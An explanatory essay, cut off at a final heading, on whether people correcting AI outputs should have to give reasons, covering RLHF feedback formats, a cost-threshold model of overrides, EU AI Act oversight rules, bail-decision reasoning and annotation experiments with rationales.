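# Should human corrections to AI outputs carry stated reasons or stay frictionless?

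## What a correction is and what a reason adds

A correction is any human act that rejects, changes or replaces something an AI system has produced. Doctors make corrections when they set aside a diagnosis that a program suggested, and paid annotators make them when they mark a chatbot's answer as wrong so that its developer can train a better chatbot. The doctor's correction is also called an override, because it sets aside an AI recommendation in a live decision. Interface designers have to decide whether people can make a correction with one click or must also give a reason. Reasons can help developers improve the system and give auditors a record to read, but they take effort to write, so people may make fewer corrections if each one requires a reason.

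Suppose a reviewer at an online shop checks the replies that an AI system drafts to customers' emails. One customer bought a laptop 41 days ago and wants to return it. According to the draft, he can, because the shop accepts returns for 60 days. The reviewer thinks this is wrong because, as she remembers it, electronics have a 30-day limit. In one version of her screen, pressing a reject button removes the draft. That is a frictionless correction, which takes effect at once and requires no further input. In another version, she can't press the button until she has typed an explanation into a text box.

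### From a click to a sentence

If the reviewer just presses reject, her rejection shows the system only that she would not send this draft. The fault could equally be the 60 days, the tone or the length.

Suppose the screen shows two drafts and she picks one. The system now has an output she prefers, but only relative to the other draft. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative. If the second draft promises 45 days in a friendlier tone, she may well choose it even though both drafts are false. Her choice also doesn't show how much better she thought it was. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that commercial chatbots often limit people to a thumbs up or down,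 or to a choice between two responses.

She could instead edit the draft and change "60" to "30". This gives the system the output she wanted, and the difference between the two versions shows where the fault was. But she has to supply the right figure herself. Lambert notes that people generally find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A reviewer who knows that 60 is wrong but has forgotten the right figure can reject the draft but not fix it.

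Even a perfect edit doesn't explain why the change was needed. Thirty days might be the limit for everything the shop sells, for electronics, or for this customer. The remaining forms are stated reasons, which a person gives to explain a correction. When annotators give a reason along with a label, researchers call it a rationale. A menu with entries such as "factual error" and "wrong tone" records the kind of fault, and the shop can count each kind over thousands of drafts, but the menu includes only the categories somebody thought of in advance. Highlighting "60 days" shows where the fault is, even when she cannot repair it. In free text she can write, "Sixty days is the limit for clothing. Electronics have thirty."

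Unlike everything before it, that last sentence applies to drafts the system has not written yet. Metz and colleagues make this distinction between feedback on an instance and feedback on a feature. In their example, a household robot's owner who prefers one placement of the remote control over another has judged an instance, while an owner who says the remote always belongs on the armrest has given the robot a rule.

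Ordering corrections from a click to a sentence only roughly orders them by effort. Changing one digit takes less time than searching a menu of twenty entries, and rewriting a whole email takes longer than typing a line about it. Still, saying more generally takes more effort. Metz and colleagues, who reviewed 141 papers, say people need a feedback mechanism that is easy to use and lets them express what they mean. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the tradeoff between richness and efficiency among the method's fundamental problems.

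To fill in a text box, a person also needs a reason she can put into words. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) doubts that she always has one. Its consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and becomes convinced that the applicant cannot lead. An algorithm has rated the applicant's leadership a 9 based on the cover letter. The assessor's judgment rests on experience and may be right, but it is harder to explain than a number, and the assessor may start to doubt it. A mandatory text box puts this assessor in a worse position than the shop's reviewer, who can cite a rule.

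### Three jobs for one click

The reviewer's correction can change what this customer receives, train the model to draft better replies, and leave a record that somebody can consult later.

Her reason hardly matters to the customer, who needs a reply with the right limit in it and gets the same reply whether or not she explains herself. The one exception is when she rejects the draft and someone else, either a colleague or the AI system, has to write the replacement. Then a reason like "electronics have thirty days" keeps that writer from repeating the mistake.

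A bare rejection may teach the model the wrong lesson, such as that customers should get shorter emails, because it is compatible with many lessons. Enough rejections of enough drafts would eventually show whether the problem was the return limit or the tone. Reasons and volume can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a shop that sees three laptop returns a week doesn't have enough volume.

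A stated reason matters most for the record. Six months later, the customer complains that a colleague of his got 60 days, and a manager opens the log. If the entry reads only "draft rejected, 14:02", the manager can see that a person intervened but not whether the intervention was justified.

A reason that serves one of these last two jobs may not serve the other. For example, "Contrary to returns policy, section 4" works for the manager, who can look up the section, but is nearly useless to a model without access to the policy.

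### How corrections train a model

The standard way to improve a language model using human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use many of these records, called preference labels, to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for a piece of text. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

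The reward model scores the model's attempts because people cannot be there to score each one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main obstacle to direct human scoring is the effort of scoring often enough, and training would also have to wait for every score.

The arithmetic behind a common type of reward model, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, shows how little a preference label contains. If the reward model gives response A the score *a* and response B the score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

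P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a pair of false drafts can serve as training data just as well as a pair of true ones. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. Some early projects let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers still reduced the marks to a binary signal before training the reward model.

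Some of the reviewer's possible corrections fit this setup. Her choice between two drafts is already a preference label. Her edit can become one if developers pair the original with the corrected version and record the corrected version as preferred. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) includes this conversion for corrections in general. If she only rejects a draft, there is no other draft to compare it with, but some training methods can use single thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals.

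The formula has no place for her sentence about clothing and electronics. It becomes training data only if developers build a separate route for it, so a company can collect thousands of such explanations and train on none of them. This kind of data is called natural-language feedback, a written comment on what is wrong or right with an output. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, rates it as more informative than simpler signals but finds that fitting it into the RLHF pipeline is not straightforward and that few researchers had tried. Comments are hard to turn into scores because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

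After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. AI systems now supply many of the preference labels. Academic studies find that these labels perform about as well as human ones, though Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

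### What "requiring a reason" can mean

Two companies may both report that their reviewers must give reasons but differ in how strict the requirement is, among other things. If the text box is optional, the reviewer can explain the laptop case and leave the box blank for the next one, where she merely disliked a phrase. This saves her effort, and the shop gets explanations only for the cases she chooses.

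The timing of the request for a reason also matters. If the reject button stays grey until the reviewer types something, she can't correct the draft without first answering. If the draft disappears first and the question appears afterwards, the correction stands even if she closes the question unanswered. This matters more when time is limited. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight counts most before an output takes effect. Suppose the shop sends every draft automatically after two minutes unless somebody rejects it. Typing a required reason uses up some of that time, and if the reviewer is still looking for the right words when it runs out, the draft is sent uncorrected.

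Under a one-sided reason requirement, people must give a reason when they reject the AI output but not when they accept it. The UK Home Office has such a requirement for a tool that recommends immigration decisions, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) give required justification as an example of extra work attached to one answer, and they expect annotators to drift towards the answer that avoids it. Their own experiment, in which people checked figures supposedly extracted by an AI, used a correction instead of a reason: some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

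An organization could also ask for reasons when people accept a draft. This removes the bias toward accepting, but it doubles the effort, or more than doubles it if most drafts are fine. EDPS mentions that, for decisions that are not urgent, operators could instead record their own judgment before they see the system's. Disagreeing then takes no more effort than agreeing when the person forms a view, and the log includes both.

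Last, the value of a written reason depends partly on whether anyone reads it. A developer can use it to fix the model. A supervisor can also put it to good use, but can hold it against her too. EDPS warns that operators sometimes refrain from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. If nobody reads the reason, writing it delays the work with no benefit beyond any improvement in her own thinking.

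### Counting the mistakes

To find out whether a text box changes behavior, researchers need to count more than clicks. A person who checks AI outputs can go wrong in two ways, and Beck and colleagues set them out in a table like this one:

| | AI output was right | AI output was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person left it in place** | Good decision | Undercorrection |
| **Person corrected it** | Overcorrection | Good decision |

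Undercorrection is the share of wrong outputs that the person left in place. Overcorrection is the share of right outputs that the person changed. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the person handled correctly.

The override rate is simpler. It is the share of AI recommendations that people set aside, and an organization can read it off its logs without knowing who was right. AP recommends it as a starting point for monitoring, as PPC Land reported in *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. But it mixes several things together. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *u* for undercorrection and *o* for overcorrection. Then

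override rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

A low rate can therefore come from a good system (small *p*), from inattentive people (large *u*), or from people who rarely reject good outputs (small *o*), and the rate alone doesn't show which. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also sees it as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgment.

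In an invented example from the shop, 20 of 100 drafts are wrong. With the plain button, the reviewer rejects 14 of the wrong drafts and 4 of the right ones, so her override rate is 18%, her undercorrection rate is 30% and her overcorrection rate is 5%. With the mandatory text box, she rejects only the drafts she is sure are wrong, which are 10 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Her override rate falls to 10%, her undercorrection rate rises to 50% and her overcorrection rate falls to zero, but her accuracy stays at 90%.

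With the text box, four more customers get a false answer and four fewer good drafts are rejected, so a study that measured only accuracy would show no difference. If a rejected good draft takes a minute to rewrite and a false promise costs the shop the price of a laptop, the plain button is better, unless the ten explanations collected through the text box are worth more than the four extra false answers cost.

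All of this assumes that someone knows the right answer. Beck and colleagues could measure undercorrection because experts had already established the right figure for every table in the experiment, and the shop can check against its returns policy. Nobody knows the right rating for the job applicant whom the algorithm scored a 9, so the override rate may be the only one of these numbers that an employer can compute.

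## What theory predicts about the price of a reason

In the invented shop example, the reviewer made eight fewer rejections once she had to explain each one. A short calculation shows which rejections a reviewer in her place would drop first, and when dropping them does harm.

### The reviewer's threshold

For a single draft, let *p* now stand for her estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Leaving a wrong draft in place causes a loss *L*. Changing a right one causes a loss *F*, such as the time a colleague spends rewriting it. Giving a reason takes effort *c*, which includes both her time and the trouble of finding the words.

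If she leaves the draft alone, she expects to lose *pL*. If she corrects it, she pays *c* for certain and also loses *F* whenever the draft was right after all. Correcting is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *c*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*F* + *c*) / (*L* + *F*).

Say a missed error is five times as bad as a false correction, so *L* = 5 and *F* = 1. With a plain reject button, *c* is 0 and the threshold is 1/6, so she rejects any draft she thinks has more than a 17% chance of being wrong. If giving a reason bothers her as much as spoiling a good draft, *c* is 1 and the threshold doubles to 1/3.

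On either screen, she rejects a draft she is 90% sure is wrong. The text box removes only the rejections she was least sure of, where she put the chance of an error between 1/6 and 1/3. If she judges her own uncertainty well, between a sixth and a third of those drafts are wrong and the rest are fine. She can't tell which are which, so the text box keeps her from spoiling the good ones and also from catching the bad ones.

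Most of the dropped rejections would have been mistakes, but they were still worth making when no reason was required. At *p* = 1/4, a rejection saves 5 a quarter of the time and loses 1 the rest of the time, an average gain of 0.5. Each dropped rejection would have gained between 0 and *c* on average, so a reviewer who weighs the losses as the shop does is right to drop them once giving a reason costs *c*.

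She may not weigh them that way, though, because the shop pays for the laptop and she does the typing. If she feels only half of *L* and *F* but all of *c*, her threshold rises to 1/2. If she feels only a fifth of *L* and *F*, it reaches 1 and she never rejects anything.

Employers can discourage corrections much more than a text box does. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

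The effort of giving a reason also varies from case to case. For a reviewer who can cite the returns policy, *c* might be 0.2, so her threshold is 20%. For the job interviewer in AP's example, who can't easily explain his judgment, it might be 4, so his threshold is 83%. If both are 60% sure that the AI is wrong, only the reviewer overrides it. Requiring a reason therefore filters out corrections that people find hard to put into words as well as those they are unsure about.

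If she also had to give a reason for accepting a draft, and giving it took the same effort, *c* would cancel from both sides of the inequality and her threshold would return to 1/6.

### Whether she looks at all

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer already has an opinion about the draft, but she usually has to do some work to form one, such as checking the returns policy. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong and checking the policy always settles the matter. If she doesn't check, she lets the draft through and expects to lose 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If she does, she spends effort on the check and, one time in ten, on writing a reason as well. With the plain button, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.5 in effort. If she must give a reason and writing it takes *c* = 1, that limit falls to 0.4, so requiring reasons makes it less worthwhile to look for errors.

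Experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose how much to check an AI's answers. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that people accept wrong AI outputs just as often when the AI explains its answer, which many researchers attributed to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In five new studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted on harder mazes, where following an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not on easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more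 money.

These studies varied the effort needed to check an output, so applying them to the effort of explaining a correction is an extrapolation. Later experiments tested it directly by attaching extra work to corrections. In 2025, the EDPS cited the maze results as evidence that well-designed explanations can make people more critical, but it also noted other research in which explanations made people rely on the AI even more.

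Extra effort doesn't always favor the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think harder, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appears. These features led people to accept fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer right ones. The effort came before the decision and was the same whatever the person decided, whereas requiring a reason for only one of the two answers adds effort to that answer alone.

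### A thousand outputs

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Reviewers check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong, first using a plain button and then having to give a reason for each correction.

| | Plain button | Required reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs caught | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 35 |
| Right outputs wrongly changed | 45 | 18 |
| Errors left after review | 65 | 53 |
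| Override rate | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Requiring a reason leaves 53 errors, compared with 65 for the plain button. However, reviewers who must give a reason miss 15 more wrong outputs, while spoiling 27 fewer right ones. The plain button is therefore better when 15*L* is greater than 27*F*, or when the loss from a missed error is more than 1.8 times the loss from a false correction. With the earlier values of *L* = 5 and *F* = 1, the total loss is 145 for the plain button and 193 for the required reason.

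The figure of 1.8 comes from the invented numbers, but any organization that knows the right answers for a sample of outputs can calculate its own by dividing the number of false corrections the requirement prevents by the number of extra errors it lets through. The actual ratio of the harm from a missed error to the harm from a false correction may be above or below that figure, depending on the work. If an AI system marks mammograms as clear, a missed error may be a missed cancer, while a false correction may mean a second look at a healthy patient. If it drafts replies to customers about opening hours, the two mistakes may do similar harm.

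The comparison leaves out the value of the reasons. To make up the difference of 48, each of the 83 reasons has to be worth about 0.58, or 1.58 if the time spent writing one counts as a loss of 1. The reasons could provide this value by helping developers improve the AI system. If reviewers who give reasons continue to catch 65% of wrong outputs and spoil 2% of right ones, the requirement breaks even once the reasons have helped reduce the number of wrong outputs from 100 to about 72, or to about 44 if writing time counts. These figures make the requirement look better than it is, because developers can also learn from the 125 plain rejections.

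### How much a reason can add

In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when both answers are equally likely. Reviewers who reject 12.5% of outputs provide about 0.54 bits per output on average, because most of their answers are easy to guess.

A menu of *k* reasons adds at most log₂ *k* bits to each correction. That maximum is 3 bits for eight entries and 4.3 for twenty, and it is reached only if reviewers use all the entries equally often. If they pick the first of eight entries 90% of the time, perhaps because it's the quickest to click, the menu adds about 0.75 bits.

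Across the thousand outputs, requiring a reason filters out some corrections, which offsets some or all of this gain. With the plain button, the accept-or-reject judgments carry about 544 bits in total. With a required reason, reviewers reject fewer outputs, and the judgments carry about 413 bits. A menu of eight reasons adds at most 249 bits across the 83 corrections, for a total of at most 662. If reviewers mostly click the first entry, the total is about 475 bits, less than with the plain button.

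Bits don't measure usefulness, however, and free text is much better than yes-or-no judgments at showing which feature of an output was at fault. If a draft has ten features that could be wrong, finding the bad one takes at least four such judgments, even if somebody chooses the drafts so that each judgment rules out as many features as possible. Real drafts arrive in the order customers write in, so finding the fault takes many more. A reviewer who types "the limit for electronics is thirty days" identifies the feature at once and supplies the right value.

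Choices between outputs don't record how strong a preference is, so a model trained on them can learn to prefer the option that people rate lower on average. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which people always rate action A at 1. They rate action B at 10 in 40% of cases but at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook what is good about it. B averages 4, but people choose A more often, so the model learns to prefer A. A sentence about what somebody liked in B would reveal the problem.

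When that survey appeared in 2023, comparisons between two outputs were the most common kind of feedback for chatbots. The survey listed drawbacks to each alternative. Numerical ratings express more but take more thought, and people use the scale differently. A menu that lacks the right option misleads the model, which treats the nearest available answer as the true one. For written comments, the survey pointed to methods that train a language model on them directly, without a reward model.

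The AI systems that now supply many of the labels can easily add an explanation to each one. The tradeoff between feedback that is detailed and feedback that is easy to give therefore matters most when a person has to make the judgment.

### Training on the corrections that remain

Fewer corrections would matter less for training if the remaining ones were a fair sample. The threshold model predicts that they aren't.

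Suppose that, of the 100 wrong outputs, 50 misstate a policy and 50 have the wrong tone. With the plain button, reviewers catch 40 of each. With a required reason, they still catch 40 policy errors, because they can cite the policy, but only 25 tone errors. The totals, 80 and 65, are the same as before. But when a reason is required, policy errors make up 62% of the errors caught, although the AI system makes both kinds equally often. Developers who read the log will probably work on policy first, and a model trained on it will have fewer tone corrections to learn from.

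Requiring a reason also makes the uncorrected outputs less reliable, which matters if developers use them as examples of good work. The share that are wrong rises from 2.3% (20 of 875) with the plain button to 3.8% (35 of 917) with a required reason. But the corrections become more reliable, as the share that change a correct output falls from 36% to 22%.

A larger log helps more with false corrections than with missing ones. If reviewers reject good drafts more or less at random, their mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of drafts. The missing tone errors stay missing however large the log gets, because the same filter applies to every new draft.

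Statisticians can correct some of this by weighting. Reviewers who give reasons catch 80% of policy errors and 50% of tone errors, so counting each caught policy error as 1/0.8 and each caught tone error as 1/0.5 restores the true 50 and 50. But developers only know those percentages if experts have independently checked a sample of outputs, including ones that nobody corrected. Weighting also can't account for a kind of error that reviewers never report.

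Repeated training can make the gap worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that training a model on feedback about its own outputs also changes which outputs people see next. Those outputs show more of the features the reward model overrates and lose the ones it underrates. If reviewers seldom report curt replies, the reward model may overrate curtness. Later drafts then become curter, until reviewers have no friendlier ones to compare them with.

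Frictionless corrections aren't a fair sample either. The same survey warns that companies may cut costs by collecting feedback freely from a product's users, and that such data can be biased or deliberately poisoned. When rejecting an output takes no effort, users can easily do it out of boredom or malice.

Under the model, a system could collect reasons with less effort from reviewers by letting every correction take effect at once and then asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases. A reviewer who expects to write one time in ten faces an average writing effort of 0.1 instead of 1, which raises her threshold for making a correction only from 16.7% to 18.3%. The reasons would then cover nearly the same range of corrections that she would make if she were never asked. If the system asked after every correction, there would still be no delay, but she would hold back some corrections because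 she would expect the question.

### The duty to give reasons

Another argument for stating reasons applies even when corrections aren't used for training. Judges and officials explain their decisions so that the people affected can understand and contest them, and so that later reviewers can see the grounds for them.

Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, applies this argument to American bail hearings, where a fixed schedule often sets the recommended amount for each offense. In Harris County, Texas, up to 45 arrested people at a time went through video hearings that lasted a minute or two each. In 2015, hearing officers set bail below the schedule in 7.2% of cases and above it in 10.7%. Judges reviewed the amounts a business day later and changed fewer than 1% of them in misdemeanor cases. Smith proposes that courts give written reasons unless they release the defendant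 on a promise to return. He expects writing the reasons to make judges engage with the law and the facts, and the record to make them accountable.

If he is right about engagement, the threshold model is incomplete. It treats *p* as fixed, but a judge who starts to write that a defendant will flee may notice that nothing in the file supports it. Writing would then improve the judgment as well as record it, but only for people who have to write. At the shop, a text box on rejections could make the reviewer reconsider before she rejects a good draft, but it can't make her reconsider a bad draft she has accepted.

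American appeals courts have been unwilling to impose such requirements. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit rejected a lower court's order for written reasons in the Harris County case, emphasizing how many opinions judges would have to write. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit rejected even a requirement to explain bail decisions orally. Smith cites an estimate that prosecutors filed more than 13 million misdemeanor cases in 2015, so the burden is real. He replies that a system that collapses when judges have to explain themselves is prosecuting too many people. He takes more seriously the objections that writing may delay decisions and that judges may resort to boilerplate. To address them, he proposes deadlines and a requirement to discuss the facts of each case.

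Smith's rule is one-sided, and he welcomes that. It would require a document to detain somebody but not to release them, so detention would take more work. The rule attaches *c* to the outcome that harms the defendant, whether or not the judge follows the schedule. Kentucky, by contrast, has asked judges for reasons when they depart from the release decision indicated by a risk score. An override rule like this attaches *c* to disagreement, even when nobody is worse off.

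People need explanations for harmful decisions even when the human and the machine agree. If an AI system recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer accepts the recommendation, the applicant has as much reason to ask why as if the officer had overridden a recommendation to approve it. A duty to the people affected therefore supports requiring reasons for adverse decisions, including those that follow the AI's advice. It does not support a rule that lets the officer refuse the loan without explanation when the AI recommends refusal, but makes her write a justification if she grants it.

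*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (text from RGPD) gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can learn the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization that campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

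The organization that uses the AI system has this obligation whether or not a reviewer overrode the AI. But it can't explain an override if the reviewer gave no reason. If the loan officer turned an AI approval into a refusal with one click, only she knows the main elements of that decision. Because her override harmed the applicant, the duty to the applicant requires a reason for it.

### Refusing without an explanation

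The opposing view is that people's authority to stop a machine shouldn't depend on their ability to say why. Part of the argument is that if a shop sends every draft unless the reviewer gives a reason not to, it in effect presumes the draft is right without requiring any justification for it.

Some corrections are also harder to explain than others. In an easy case from AP, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the assessor can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Other corrections rest on experience that the person can't fully describe, as with the job interviewer. AP describes this kind of discretion as part of what a human adds to an automated decision. An organization that accepts only corrections with good written arguments loses some of it.

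Urgency also favors letting operators stop a machine without stating a reason. An operator who sees a machine behaving strangely may have to stop it before she understands what is wrong. If she is mistaken, the result is usually an interruption, and she can look for the reason afterwards.

But a feeling that somebody can't explain may also be a prejudice. AP acknowledges that people have biases an algorithm may lack. EDPS cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from a system that wasn't, and the researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. With one-click overrides, a biased lender could turn down applicants the AI had approved and leave no record of why.

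Requiring a written reason offers limited protection against this lender, because she can type an acceptable one. An auditor can learn more by comparing how often she overrides approvals for different groups of applicants, which requires no reasons. Reasons would help the auditor judge single cases, where there is no pattern to find.

The argument for unexplained refusal is much stronger when the person only stops the machine than when she replaces its decision with her own. If the shop's reviewer blocks a draft, the customer waits for another reply, but if an interviewer rejects an applicant whom the algorithm favored, the applicant loses a job. The interviewer's uncertainty about how to explain her decision is a poor excuse for not explaining it to the applicant. AP observes that such judgments are hard to put into words, which is a reason to accept a short, imperfect explanation, such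 as a description of what the applicant said.

Stopping a system can also do harm. Halting one that dispatches ambulances may lead to deaths, so *F* is very high there. In the threshold model, a high *F* already means that operators should be surer before they act. Requiring them to type a reason is a bad way to make them surer, because it delays them most when they have the least time.

### What European rules require

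The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI protects the ability to override outputs and doesn't mention reasons. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

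Article 14 doesn't forbid organizations from asking for reasons. A one-line explanation after the fact would hardly limit anyone's ability to override an output. A mandatory form that delays an override until it's too late to take effect is harder to reconcile with the rule that people must be able to override an output in any situation.

Only one provision of the Article adds work to a particular answer, and it adds that work to agreeing with the AI. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organization using it may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. In the threshold model, adding work to acceptance makes reviewers more willing to reject the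 AI output.

None of these obligations applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

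The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems was ready, the one on quality management. The standards still in development could give more detail on how an override should work.

European data protection law already restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. To show that its decisions fall outside this restriction, an organization needs human involvement that is more than "a token gesture", as AP quotes from the EU's guidelines. Written reasons could help show this, but the guidelines' test is whether the person can influence the decision and considers all the relevant data.

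In its consultation document, AP asks organizations to work out on what grounds and in what ways assessors may override the algorithm. This means settling the acceptable grounds in advance, which is different from requiring a long written justification for each override. AP has since turned the consultation into guidelines, which Digital Government announced in July 2025 in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*.

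EDPS comes closest to mentioning a required reason. Its advice on training operators says they "might also need to provide feedback or an explanation" when they reject an output. The document presents this as something an organization's procedures may include, and states that it offers no legal interpretation.

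## Annotation experiments: labels given with and without reasons

Smith expects judges to decide better if they have to write down their reasons. Researchers can test the same idea on paid annotators by asking some for a label alone and others for a label with a rationale, then comparing both with experts' labels. In the main experiment, annotators asked for a rationale had to give one whichever label they chose. The effort *c* therefore cancels out, as it did for the reviewer who had to explain acceptances as well as rejections, so any difference in accuracy must come from something other than reluctance to disagree.

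### The search-relevance experiment

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues compared ratings given with and without reasons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. Workers saw a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and a web page. They rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task they gave only the rating, while in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. If the text didn't help, for example because the page was mostly pictures, they typed a fixed phrase instead, which they did about 10% of the time.

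The researchers settled on copied excerpts after several pilot studies. A program can check whether an excerpt comes from the page, but it can't easily check a comment in the worker's own words. When the instructions didn't mention length, workers copied too little to be useful.

The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in each of three versions of the task (the third is described below), for a total of 10,500 ratings. Anyone could take part, and there were no test questions to catch careless workers. The researchers measured accuracy against earlier ratings by assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs evaluations of search engines. The assessors had rated 54% of the pages relevant.

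| | Rating only | Rating with rationale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| One worker, three levels of relevance | 47% | 64% |
| Five workers pooled, relevant or not | 86% | 92% |
| Five workers pooled, three levels | 75% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa), relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers ignored the content of the rationales when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came only from requiring workers to give them. The pooled answers of three workers who gave rationales were right almost 90% of the time, more often than those of five workers who didn't.

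The agreement and accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, though. Workers who agree that often but are right only 65% of the time must share many of their mistakes. Pooling can't remove shared mistakes, yet five pooled ratings were right 86% of the time. Results were better with rationales on every measure, but the exact sizes of the gains are less reliable.

Two later papers use the same data. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the experiment, and *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes it further. The three papers therefore count as one experiment.

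### Time and pay

McDonnell and colleagues expected rationales to slow people down, so in a pilot study they paid $0.05 for a rating and $0.10 for a rating with a rationale. But workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took about the same time either way. In the main experiment, these experienced workers averaged 27 seconds without a rationale and 29 seconds with one. Everyone in that experiment earned $0.05 per task, or roughly $6 an hour at that speed.

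Those averages describe only the workers who reached 20 tasks, about 33 (8%) of the roughly 415 on each version, though they produced about half of the ratings. These workers had been slower on their early tasks, and they took longer to speed up when they had to give rationales. McDonnell and colleagues plot the fall in time per task but give no average for newcomers. A newcomer who needed two minutes to find a good excerpt would have earned $1.50 an hour, so people who found the extra step hard had a reason to quit before they became experienced.

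Giving reasons can take much longer in other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who compared two long AI responses took 9% longer if they also marked passages in them. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged AI responses and then explained their thinking aloud. The explanations took about five times as long as the judgments.

| | Form of the reason | Label alone | Label with reason |
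| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDonnell and colleagues, experienced workers | Copied excerpt | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Marked passages | 419 seconds | 455 seconds |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, helpfulness | Spoken explanation | 57 seconds | 333 seconds |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, harmlessness | Spoken explanation | 56 seconds | 365 seconds |

Putting a judgment into words is extra work, whereas pointing to a passage adds little time if the annotator had to find it anyway. But Kutlu and colleagues report that annotation time doubled in a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues, in which three people highlighted phrases in movie reviews to help train a classifier. This may be because the instructions asked for several phrases per review. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* cites the 2007 study as evidence that rationales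 add little burden.

### Checking another worker's label

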